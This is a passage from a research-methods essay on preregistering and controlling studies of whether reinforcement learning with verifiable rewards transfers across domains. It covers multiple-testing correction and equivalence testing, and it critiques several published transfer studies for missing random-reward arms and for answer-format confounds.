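The four grades can't be combined into a single distance from mathematics, because LiveCodeBench is closer than HeadQA in skill but further away in format. Separate grades help predict where gains will appear. If correctness rewards build reasoning, gains should be largest on tasks that share the skill, whatever their format. If the model has mainly learned where to put its answers, gains should be largest on tasks that share the format. Adding answer options to the mathematics problems helps distinguish these explanations, because it changes only the format.

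Researchers have to record how far each task is from training before they see the scores. Otherwise they can label any task the model fails "far from training" and any task it passes "a hard test of generalisation".

At least one task should be one that a program can't score. Transfer matters most for these tasks, since developers can train directly on the ones a program can score. If a study includes only checkable tasks, researchers have to assume that the result extends to the others. Checkable tests also require a short answer placed where a program will find it, whatever their subject. All 12 of Huan and colleagues' tests have answers or constraints that a program can check.

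Scoring such a task is harder. The raters shouldn't know which arm an answer came from, and they need a written guide fixed beforehand. A language model can rate answers at scale, but its ratings need checking against a second source. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) used an automatic judge to decide whether models had correctly refused to act on weak evidence. For one deliberately mistrained model, the judge counted 56.2% of the answers as correct. In two separate rating sessions, also run with language models but without the arm labels, the figure was 5.0%. Relying on the automatic judge would have given the study a wrong result for its control arm.

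### What the plan has to contain

Psychologists adopted preregistration after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published results. In one project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

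Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents has entries for the exact model version (for open models, a hash of the weights), the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the rules for handling refused or malformed answers, and a statement that data collection has not begun. She wrote it for behavioural experiments, in which researchers prompt existing models, so a transfer study needs further entries about training. The examples below describe an invented study of RLVR on mathematics.

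| Entry | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and versions | Five named tests, with release date, number of questions and answer-reading program | Dropping tests on which the model got worse |
| Predicted direction and size | +3 points on average over the five; no change on HeadQA | Calling any pattern the expected one |
| Primary comparison | Correct rewards minus random rewards | Falling back on the starting model if the random arm does well |
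| Prompts and decoding | Full prompts, temperature, 8 attempts per question and one token limit for all arms | Tuning the settings for one arm |
| Checkpoint rule | Step 300 in every run | Picking the step with the best out-of-domain scores |
| Seeds | Seeds 1 to 6, paired across arms | Adding runs until the result is significant |
| Exclusions | Unreadable answers count as wrong; only a hardware failure allows a rerun | Discarding inconvenient answers or runs |
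| Correction for many tasks | Holm's method over the five tests | Presenting one lucky test as a finding |
| No transfer | Upper limit of the 90% interval for the average is below 2 points | Reading an imprecise result as a null, or a null as imprecise |

The plan should also describe what the researchers did before writing it. Vaccaro asks how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts in a pilot is normal, but the researchers may have chosen one because it produced the result they expected, and readers can't allow for that unless they know about the other 14.

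The template allows decisions that depend on data if the plan states the rule for making them in advance. In Vaccaro's example, pilot accuracy below 20% calls for a longer context, and accuracy above 90% calls for harder questions from a reserve set. A transfer study can use such a rule to replace a task with a named substitute if the starting model scores too low or too high on it. Because the replacement happens before any training, it can't favour tasks that happened to show a gain.

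Researchers need to time the registration of their plan more carefully in a transfer study than in most experiments. Training takes days, but running a finished model on another benchmark may take only minutes, so the list of tasks is the easiest thing to search over for a favorable result. They should therefore register the plan before the first out-of-domain evaluation of any trained checkpoint, including those from pilot runs.

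### Correcting for many tasks

The simplest way to avoid needing a correction for multiple tests is to have one primary result, such as the difference between the arms averaged over all the tasks. But an average can hide an outlier such as ACPBench, or gains and losses that cancel, so the individual tasks need their own tests as secondary results.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive among the out-of-domain tasks at or below 5%. The researchers sort the p-values of m tasks from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose five tasks give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. The thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass and the third fails, so the study can claim effects on two tasks, instead of the four it would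 have claimed by comparing every p-value with 0.05.

Longer task lists require more runs. With 12 tasks, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0042, and keeping the same power at that threshold takes about 75% more runs, according to the formula for the number of runs. This is a reason to choose five or six tasks that differ in the four properties above, instead of every benchmark the evaluation software supports.

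Holm's method is also stricter than necessary when results are correlated across tasks, as they will be if the same trained models take every test. Relabelling the arms takes this correlation into account. With six pairs of runs, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the arm labels within pairs. For each arrangement, the researchers recompute the test statistic for every task and record the largest. A task's corrected p-value is the share of the 64 arrangements whose largest statistic is at least as big as the task's observed statistic. It can't go below 1/64, or about 0.016. With three pairs the minimum is 1/8, so three seeds can never reach significance with this method.

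### Deciding what counts as no transfer

A non-significant difference doesn't show that transfer is absent. To draw that conclusion, researchers have to name the smallest effect they would care about. If it is 2 points, an estimate of 0.5 with an interval from −0.5 to 1.5 supports the conclusion that any transfer is smaller than that. The same estimate with an interval from −3.5 to 4.5 doesn't, because the interval includes effects larger than 2 points.

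This standard also requires enough runs. If the true effect is zero and the average score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, about four runs per arm give an 80% chance that the upper limit falls below 2 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same chance requires 78 runs per arm. Researchers who can't do that many should state in their plan that the study won't be able to show an absence of transfer.

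### Three preregistered studies

None of the three preregistered training studies below tested whether training in one subject improves performance in another. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied how faulty tests affect the training of coding models. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studied random faults in the training of a model that uses software tools. Yin trained a model to recognise weak evidence.

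| | Zhang | Sakib | Yin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the main arms | Rewards from weak or thorough program tests | Same or separate random faults for all answers to a prompt | Correct or mismatched training answers |
| Source of the reward | Program | Program | Language model |
| Models | Three, from three families | One, with 2 billion parameters | One in the main comparison, with 14 billion |
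| Seeds per arm | 5 | 3 | 1 recorded |
| Most distant test | Another set of Python problems | New kinds of fault in the same simulator | Prompts from the same task families |

**Weak and thorough tests.** Zhang used GRPO to train models on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. Rewards in one arm came from these tests, and rewards in the other came from about 105 tests per problem. The preregistered question was whether training with the weak tests lowered the score on 292 held-out problems by more than 1.5 points. For the Qwen model, the arm with thorough tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper limit for the difference was 0.75, so the loss was smaller than the 1.5-point margin. The pooled results for the other two model families also met the margin. The Llama model's results on the MBPP problems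 alone did not, because the intervals were wider.

This is a good example of how to show that an effect is small, but it doesn't measure transfer from correctness rewards, because both arms had informative rewards. In the Qwen experiment, both arms improved by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, the second set of problems. However, those problems also ask for short Python programs, and the experiment had no random-reward arm for comparison.

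The study also shows how a result on tasks chosen after seeing the data can weaken under further checks. Zhang looked separately at the 47 held-out MBPP problems whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs. On these, the arm with thorough tests was ahead in all five seeds of the Qwen model, by 1.60 points on average, but 1.39 points behind in the DeepSeek-Coder model. Zhang also calculated the result for 106 ways of choosing the group of problems, and allowing for that much choice gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.39. The finding should be treated as exploratory, as Zhang had labelled it from the start.

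The plan required a hand check of 20 programs that had been classified as wrong before the main runs could begin. The check failed because reviewers overturned six of the classifications. The figures in the plan implied that the check had only about a 1% chance of passing. Zhang then added a rule that any future requirement must have at least an 80% chance of being met if the method works. The same calculation is worth doing for the main hypothesis of any plan.

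In Sakib's simulated back office, a model handles customer requests with software tools that sometimes fail. An attempt may score worse than the rest of its GRPO group only because it encountered more faults. To prevent this, one arm used the same schedule of faults for all eight attempts at a request, while the other used a separate schedule for each attempt. The main measure was the success rate averaged over training. Sakib's plan required the shared-schedule arm to lead by at least 3 points on average and lead with every seed.

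The differences were +5.4, −0.2 and +5.9 points. Their average of 3.7 met the threshold, but the negative one didn't meet the other condition, so Sakib reports a miss. Success at the end of training was 5.1 points higher in the shared arm, and higher with all three seeds. Without a plan, Sakib could easily have presented that as the main result.

Failing the requirement is still weak evidence against a benefit. If the true difference and spread were as measured, all three seeds would agree only about 64% of the time. A requirement based only on the average, reported with an interval, would have made better use of the data.

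The closest thing to a transfer test used two kinds of fault that never occurred in training. The shared arm was 2.3 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +5.2, which met the registered condition that it be no more than 3 points worse. The tools, requests and scoring were the same as in training, so by the four grades above, the task was barely different from the training task.

Sakib also stated a confidence for each prediction. Sakib was 90% confident in a prediction about how often faulty grading would create false differences between correct attempts, and it came true. Sakib was 65% confident that sharing would improve learning by 3 points when the grader made errors, but the measured difference was 0.3. Comparing these confidences with the results lets readers judge how well the researcher understood the system beforehand.

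Yin tested how models handle weak evidence by asking them to act on analyses with a statistical flaw, such as ignoring people who didn't answer a survey. The right response was to refuse or to qualify the conclusion. After SFT and GRPO, correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of 40 answers. The trained model wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound claims, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything. A placebo model, trained on answers shuffled among the prompts, refused 91.1% of the sound claims.

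The task is close to what a transfer study needs for its uncheckable test, but the study trained on that task directly. The training prompts came from the same task families as the test prompts, and the public record doesn't show that the individual prompts differed. The 40 answers came from only eight templates. The reward wasn't a programmatic check, and SFT alone reached 100%, so no improvement can be attributed to reinforcement. The placebo was also incomplete, since according to Yin's appendix, shuffling changed the answers in the SFT stage but none of the 1,063 targets in the GRPO stage.

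A general reasoning model of similar size, not trained on weak evidence, refused correctly in 10% of cases, compared with 25% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. This is the study's only result that bears on transfer. It suggests that general reasoning training may not help here, but only weakly, because the two models differ in much more than one stage of training.

The main result comes from a test that Yin added a few days after freezing the main predictions on 1 September 2026. This test puts the model under pressure to act. When the prompt openly asked for an evaluation, the untrained model already refused correctly in 75% to 85% of cases, which left little room for improvement. Yin discloses the addition in a table that separates original, added and retrospective parts of the study. A change from 25% to 100% is hard to explain by the choice of test alone, but it is best treated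 as a strong exploratory result.

### Proving when the plan was written

Yin dated the plan with local records and content hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If researchers publish the hash first and the plan later, anyone can check that the two match. But a hash kept on the researchers' own computer doesn't show when the plan was written, because they could write the plan after the experiment and calculate its hash then. Yin acknowledges that no third party notarised the records.

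Sakib sent only the hash, not the plan, to two independent timestamping authorities. Each returned a signed statement of the hash and the time, using the internet standard RFC 3161. Anyone can verify the signatures. Backdating the plan would require both authorities to be compromised or to collude with the researcher.

A code repository falls between these two. Zhang released the whole series of plans with the study's code. A repository's owner can rewrite the dates in its history, so a public copy on someone else's server at the time of registration is better evidence.

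Even a reliable timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. A researcher could have timestamped ten plans and published the one whose predictions came true. A public registry makes this harder if it lists every plan under the researcher's name. A timestamp also doesn't show that the experiments came after the plan. Sakib discloses that one of the 14 training runs had finished before the plan was frozen, and that earlier checks had used the test tasks.

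To help show that the training runs began after the plan was written, researchers can state in the plan that the seeds will come from a public random number due on a later date, such as a lottery draw. Runs with those seeds can't have started before that date, though this doesn't rule out unreported pilots with other seeds.

### Objections

Critics worry that preregistration favours confirmatory work. Many discoveries about language models began when someone noticed something odd, and a reviewer with a checklist may mark down a paper that began this way. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and publish what they find, as long as they label it as exploratory. Zhang's study supports her, since its abstract includes an exploratory finding that about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Reviewers may still mark down labelled work, depending on how journals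 and conferences use preregistration. Journals and conferences could reduce this risk by accepting exploratory studies of transfer as exploratory and asking for a plan only when a paper claims to have tested a prediction.

Another objection is that researchers can run everything first and register afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that nothing stops a determined liar, but her template makes lying riskier by requiring a history of pilots and a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun. In RLVR, computing logs add some protection, since a day-long run on eight processors leaves records. A quick evaluation leaves fewer, which is another reason for the statement to cover evaluations. Most selection probably isn't deliberate, and a plan works well at keeping researchers from fooling themselves.

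Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can repeat it. Vaccaro answers that the low cost also makes it easier to search for a favourable version of the experiment. In transfer studies, each side has a point about a different stage. Few outsiders can repeat the training, so that stage needs preregistration. But if the researchers release the trained weights, others can cheaply test them on tasks the study left out.

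Researchers who release their code and weights still need to fix their plan in advance. The release lets others reproduce the published results, but it doesn't show which tasks, prompts and checkpoints the researchers abandoned. Re-running a two-task study of science and planning would reproduce its 35.6-point gain exactly, even if the researchers had tried other tasks and dropped them.

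## How published transfer studies measure up

Nobody seems to have counted how many RLVR papers test several model families, repeat their training runs, include control arms or use tests newer than the model. Some papers that omit a control explain why.

### What papers say about repeated runs

Some machine-learning conferences ask authors to complete a checklist with a question about error bars. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) answers that error bars are "rarely reported in LLM RLVR studies" because of the computing power required. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) answers "No", citing limited computing power and money, and adds that its evaluation resembles that of earlier influential papers. These limits are real obstacles, but following earlier papers doesn't make results from a single run more reliable.

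*Two is better than one* (2026) answers "Yes", but its intervals account only for variation from the choice of test questions. It didn't repeat training because each run takes several days. Instead, it evaluated the model every 20 steps so that its main claim wouldn't depend on the final score alone. This reduces the risk that the result reflects one unusually good checkpoint, but it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

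Other groups do repeat their runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* used three seeds for each of three training settings at two model sizes, for a total of 18 runs. At 7 billion parameters, the three settings ranked in the same order with every seed.

### Seven studies and six controls

The table below scores seven studies that trained models in one domain and tested them in others:

- Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared released models with their starting models and also trained models on single domains.
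- Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained on exercises and puzzles that a program generates.
- Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. (This is a different work from Yin's study of weak evidence.)
- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, varied the order of the training domains.
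- The other three are the studies by Huan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*.

These are prominent or recent studies with contrasting designs. They aren't a representative sample, so the table can't show how common each control is. "No" means the study reports no such control for its main training comparison.

| Study | Random-reward arm tested out of domain | SFT arm | Two or more families | Out-of-domain tests newer than the model | Preregistered tasks | Repeated training runs |
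|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No | No | For mathematics training | No | No | No |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | No | No | On mathematics tests only | Yes (generated) | No | Unclear |
| Yin and colleagues | No | Yes, on other data | Yes | No (AIME 2026 is in domain) | No | Two seeds for one setting |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Huan and colleagues | No | Yes, on the same problems | No | No | No | No |
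| Rahman and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Counterexample Generation* | No | Before RL, not in parallel | No | No | No | Four seeds |

None of the seven studies tested a random-reward arm outside the training domain, so none can isolate the effect of the correctness signal there. Peer review doesn't always require a random-reward or SFT arm. *Breaking Barriers* has neither and is in the programme of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

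### *Breaking Barriers*: 18 released models

Hu and colleagues tested 18 released models and their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. On average, the trained models scored 2.87 points higher than their starting models in the domains of their training data and 3.19 points lower in other domains. They conclude that gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish in domains that need a different kind of reasoning.

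The averages are less certain than they look, because changes outside the training domain range from −27.9 to +24.3 points. Treating the 18 models as independent gives a 95% interval from −9.7 to +3.3 for the average change, and from −2.4 to +14.5 for the gap between the two averages. Most of the models' individual changes are statistically significant because each model answered thousands of test questions. But for a claim about RLVR models in general, the sample size is at most 18, and five of those models share one starting model.

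Some of the scores also point to problems with answer formats. These are in percent:

| Starting model | Test | Before RL | After RL | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP (coding) | 0.5 | 76.8 | The 3-billion-parameter version scored 67.3 before RL |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | MBPP | 5.0 | 81.7 | As above |
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT | MATH-500 | 8.0 | 77.4 | The same model scored 81.2 on GSM8K |
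| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TabFact (true or false) | 64.2 | 7.1 | Guessing would score about 50 |

A 14-billion-parameter coding model isn't worse at Python than the 3-billion-parameter version, so the first two starting scores probably reflect unreadable answers. Without those two pairs, the average change in the training domain falls from +2.87 to −0.2 points. In the last row, the problem is in the score after training, where a loss of readable answers looks like a loss of skill at checking facts.

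The choice of starting model can reverse a result too. The study's June 2025 version compared Eurus-2-7B-PRIME with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found a gain of 46.3 points outside the trained model's training domains. The revised version compares the same trained model with Eurus-2-7B-SFT and finds a loss of 3.7 points. The revised comparison is better because it excludes the effect of the intermediate SFT stage. In the earlier set of 14 models, this substitution alone would have moved the average out-of-domain change from −1.5 points to −5.0.

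Even with accurate scores, comparing released models can't show what RLVR caused, because developers often change several things at once. The study lists instruction following as the RL domain of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which scores 56.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 2.9% for its starting model. Training on instruction following is unlikely to have caused such a large gain, so another stage of the developer's training probably contributed.

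### *Breaking Barriers*: training on one domain at a time

To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on 40,000 mathematics problems, 40,000 coding problems and 40,000 knowledge questions. All three runs used GRPO with the same settings and made one pass through the data. The mathematics run gained 3.13 points in its own domain and lost 1.81 elsewhere. The coding run gained 4.21 points in its own domain and lost 1.08 elsewhere. The knowledge run lost 3.10 points in its own domain and gained 0.54 elsewhere.

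The out-of-domain loss of 1.81 points for mathematics depends on how the tests are averaged. The study weights each test by its number of questions and repetitions. Weighting all 12 tests equally gives a gain of about 0.5 points instead. Eight of the 12 scores rose, including six of the seven coding scores.

The mathematics run dropped most on FinBench, a set of financial questions, where it lost 7.3 points. But the coding run also lost 4.8 points there, and the knowledge run 10.6. A loss that occurs with every training subject probably has a common cause, such as a change in answer format. The coding and knowledge runs are therefore a partial control. They help separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of RLVR on any subject, but they can't replace a random-reward arm, because all three runs rewarded correct answers.

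Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the two figures is about 5 points for both models, and conclude that weak generalisation is inherent in the training process. The equal gaps hide a change of sign outside mathematics, from a significant loss to a significant gain. The two models also changed on different tests:

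| Test | Qwen distillation: start (%) | Change (points) | Llama: start (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | −2.8 | 20.1 | +33.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | +2.0 | 46.7 | +5.1 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | +1.0 | 55.3 | +10.9 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | −0.1 | 58.7 | −0.2 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | −7.3 | 28.5 | +1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | +2.8 | 8.0 | +0.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | +3.7 | 49.4 | +3.6 |
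| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | −0.3 | 15.3 | −1.0 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | +4.0 | 56.1 | −16.6 |

The study's main pattern is that training on mathematics helps coding but not knowledge-heavy subjects. In the Llama run, however, average scores rose on the knowledge tests and fell on the coding tests. The 33-point rise in medicine is unlikely to reflect new medical knowledge, since the training problems were mathematical and the starting score was about what guessing would give.

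Some later runs may have used a different evaluation from the one that produced the starting scores, since their scores all dropped by similar amounts. The starting model scored 84.2% on MATH-500, and the three original runs scored between 84.7% and 87.1%. In a longer mathematics run, the checkpoint after one pass scored only 72.6%, and every other later run from the same model scored between 66.0% and 73.0%.

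Such a change would affect the later runs' gains over the starting model but not comparisons between checkpoints of one run. Between steps 100 and 1,200 of the longer run, the gain in mathematics rose from 1.7 to 4.7 points, while the score change outside mathematics went from −0.3 to −1.5. These trends are probably more reliable than the gains over the starting model, although they come from one run.

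The design can support a claim about the particular models trained. One small Qwen-based model improved at mathematics, did slightly better on most coding tests and showed no consistent gain in other subjects. The design can't show that RLVR in general fails to transfer, because the second model family gave a different pattern and each setting had only one training run.

### Generated tasks in Reasoning Gym

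Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, in areas such as algebra, logic and games. The generated problems are new to the model, which isn't known to be true of the out-of-domain tests in any other study in the table. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised the score on cognition tasks, such as continuing a sequence, by 13.3 points.

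Stojanovski and colleagues interpret these gains as transferable reasoning skills. The model trained on games doesn't fit that interpretation well, because its algebra score rose by 21.8 points even though it barely improved at games. The researchers suggest that skill at satisfying constraints transferred, but the model had gained little of that skill from the games. Learning the answer format would explain the result at least as well. The training reward included 0.2 for correct formatting, and the reward curves jump early as the model learns the format. The published scores count only correct answers, but whether an answer is counted as correct still depends on its format. Adding an arm rewarded only for formatting would separate the two explanations.

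The results cover 16 of the 29 possible pairs of a training category with a different test category, and 13 of those 16 scores rose. Fixing the list of pairs in advance would have ruled out selective reporting, though the missing pairs aren't evidence of it. The number of training runs is uncertain, because "three independent runs" for each evaluation could mean training three models or scoring one model three times.

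In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were trained on the library's mathematics tasks and then tested on MATH and GSM8K. On MATH, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama 1.1. The standard error of each difference is about 0.9 points, so only Qwen's gain is clear. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, which is well within the error. The MATH prompt contained no solved examples, while the GSM8K prompt contained eight, which already show the answer format. A model that had mainly learned how to present answers would therefore gain more on MATH.

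The cross-domain results support the claim that training one Qwen model on generated tasks raises its scores on many other generated tasks. They don't show whether the model reasons better or presents its answers better.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

Yin and colleagues asked whether the training problems or the type of reward matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run. Some runs used an answer check. Others used a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to score whole responses and never sees the correct answer. Some of the results, in percent:

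| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval | MBPP | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 79.4 |
| SFT on mathematics | 65.8 | 10.1 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 25.5 |

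Most of the coding gain needed neither mathematics problems nor an answer check. Without the other runs, the second row's gain of 24.4 points on HumanEval would look like strong transfer from mathematics to coding. Training on chat prompts raised the same score by 23.8 points, although only 4.4% of those prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The two mathematics runs used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the reward. The run with the answer check scored higher than the run with the reward model by 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three problems out of 164, and by 3.5 points on MBPP. The reward model isn't equivalent to a random reward, however, because it may partly recognise correct answers, as Yin and colleagues point out.

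Yin and colleagues also argue that the models learned to reason better. Their evidence is that reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6% after mathematics RLVR, while format errors were rare throughout. That analysis covers only mathematics, and format clearly mattered in coding. A separate run that stopped after one pass through the mathematics problems scored 7.3% on HumanEval, far below the untrained model, while the main run scored 81.1% after five passes. They attribute such early scores mostly to how fast each run learns the response format. Repairing badly written line breaks raised the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1%.

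The second model family supports this suspicion. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, and the same mathematics training raised its HumanEval score by only 1.8 points. Its conversation score rose from 26.0% to 27.2%, while the Qwen base model's rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. The share of the Qwen model's Arena-Hard responses that hit the length limit fell from a quarter before training to 3.2% afterwards, so some of its apparent improvement in conversation may come from learning when to end a response.

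The SFT comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary, because the SFT model was trained on solutions to a different set of problems. It scored 10.1% on GPQA-Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers were probably unreadable or unfinished. On AIME it scored 14.8%, about the same as the RLVR model's 14.3%.

Yin and colleagues repeated one of their settings, a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts, with a second seed. Most scores differed by at most 2.1 points, but the GPQA-Diamond score differed by 4.0. The 5.6-point gap on that test between the two mathematics runs could therefore be due to chance.

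For one base model, the experiment shows that training on chat prompts with a reward model can raise coding test scores as much as training on mathematics prompts with an answer check. This is evidence against attributing the coding gain to training on verified mathematics.

### The order of training domains

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. They used only this model because of limited computing resources. Training on each of the four subjects raised the MATH-500 score by 18 to 26 points, and they conclude that mathematical reasoning benefits from training in almost any domain.

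The starting scores make that conclusion doubtful. After one training step, the model scored between 36.4% and 41.8% on MATH-500, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model without training. Even after training, the four models scored between 58.4% and 66.3%, below the untrained model's 71.6%. In a later part of the paper, the model trained on mathematics scores 82.8% on the same test, so the score evidently depends heavily on how the model is evaluated.

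Comparing the four final scores avoids the problem, because every run began from the same model. The model trained on mathematics finished at 66.3% and the one trained on logic at 60.6%. Training on mathematics added about 6 points more than training on logic, with one run of each. The other 20 or so points of apparent gain appeared after training on either subject.

The experiments on training order are stronger. A model that trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% on MATH-500 and 40.8% on GPQA. In the reverse order, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. Yang and colleagues then added puzzles or logic as a third domain and tried all six orders of each set:

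| Order within the three-domain sequence | Sequences | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics before science | 6 | 80.5–84.0 | 35.9–39.4 |
| Science before mathematics | 6 | 77.0–79.7 | 26.3–32.4 |

The ranges don't overlap on either test. The 12 sequences aren't exact replicates, and some may share early stages, but the consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. The cause is less clear. All the science training questions were multiple choice, so later training on mathematics may have weakened the model's tendency to answer with an option. Re-scoring the outputs would test this. The results support the claim that training order affects this model's scores, but they don't show that the model forgets how to reason about science.

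Logic and puzzles gained little from training on other subjects. Training on logic raised the logic score by 76.6 points, while training on the other three subjects raised it by 3.6 to 12.8. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in their GURU study of six domains. In Tu and colleagues' summary, mathematics, coding and science benefit more broadly from training across domains, while less familiar areas such as logic, simulation and tables improve when the training covers them directly. Both groups link the difference to pretraining, which probably contained much more mathematics than logic puzzles. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

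### A minimum standard for RLVR papers

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR training and evaluation. Until a study meets it, they argue, readers should treat gains in reasoning as provisional. It asks for:

- curves of accuracy against the number of attempts, with equal budgets for both models and a measure of variance
- the calibration error and the number of questions the model declines
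- a stress test of the judge if a language model scores the answers, for example by changing the prompt or format
- an explicit check for contamination
- a reward for following instructions or formats, or at least a separate test of instruction following

Yin and colleagues meet some of these standards. They plot accuracy for up to 32 attempts per problem for the trained and untrained models, and use a second judge to score the conversations. With that judge, the mathematics RLVR model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 64.2% to 32.8%, but the chat-trained model stayed ahead.

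The standard mainly covers whether a gain is real and how much reliability is lost in getting it. To support a claim of transfer, it would also need a random-reward arm, an SFT arm on the same problems, replication in several model families, and out-of-domain tasks fixed in advance. It includes reporting variance, but Tu and colleagues discuss variance across repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

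A study could therefore meet every item and still attribute a gain to correct rewards when random rewards would have produced it too. Most of the missing controls require more training runs, but choosing the out-of-domain tasks in advance does not.
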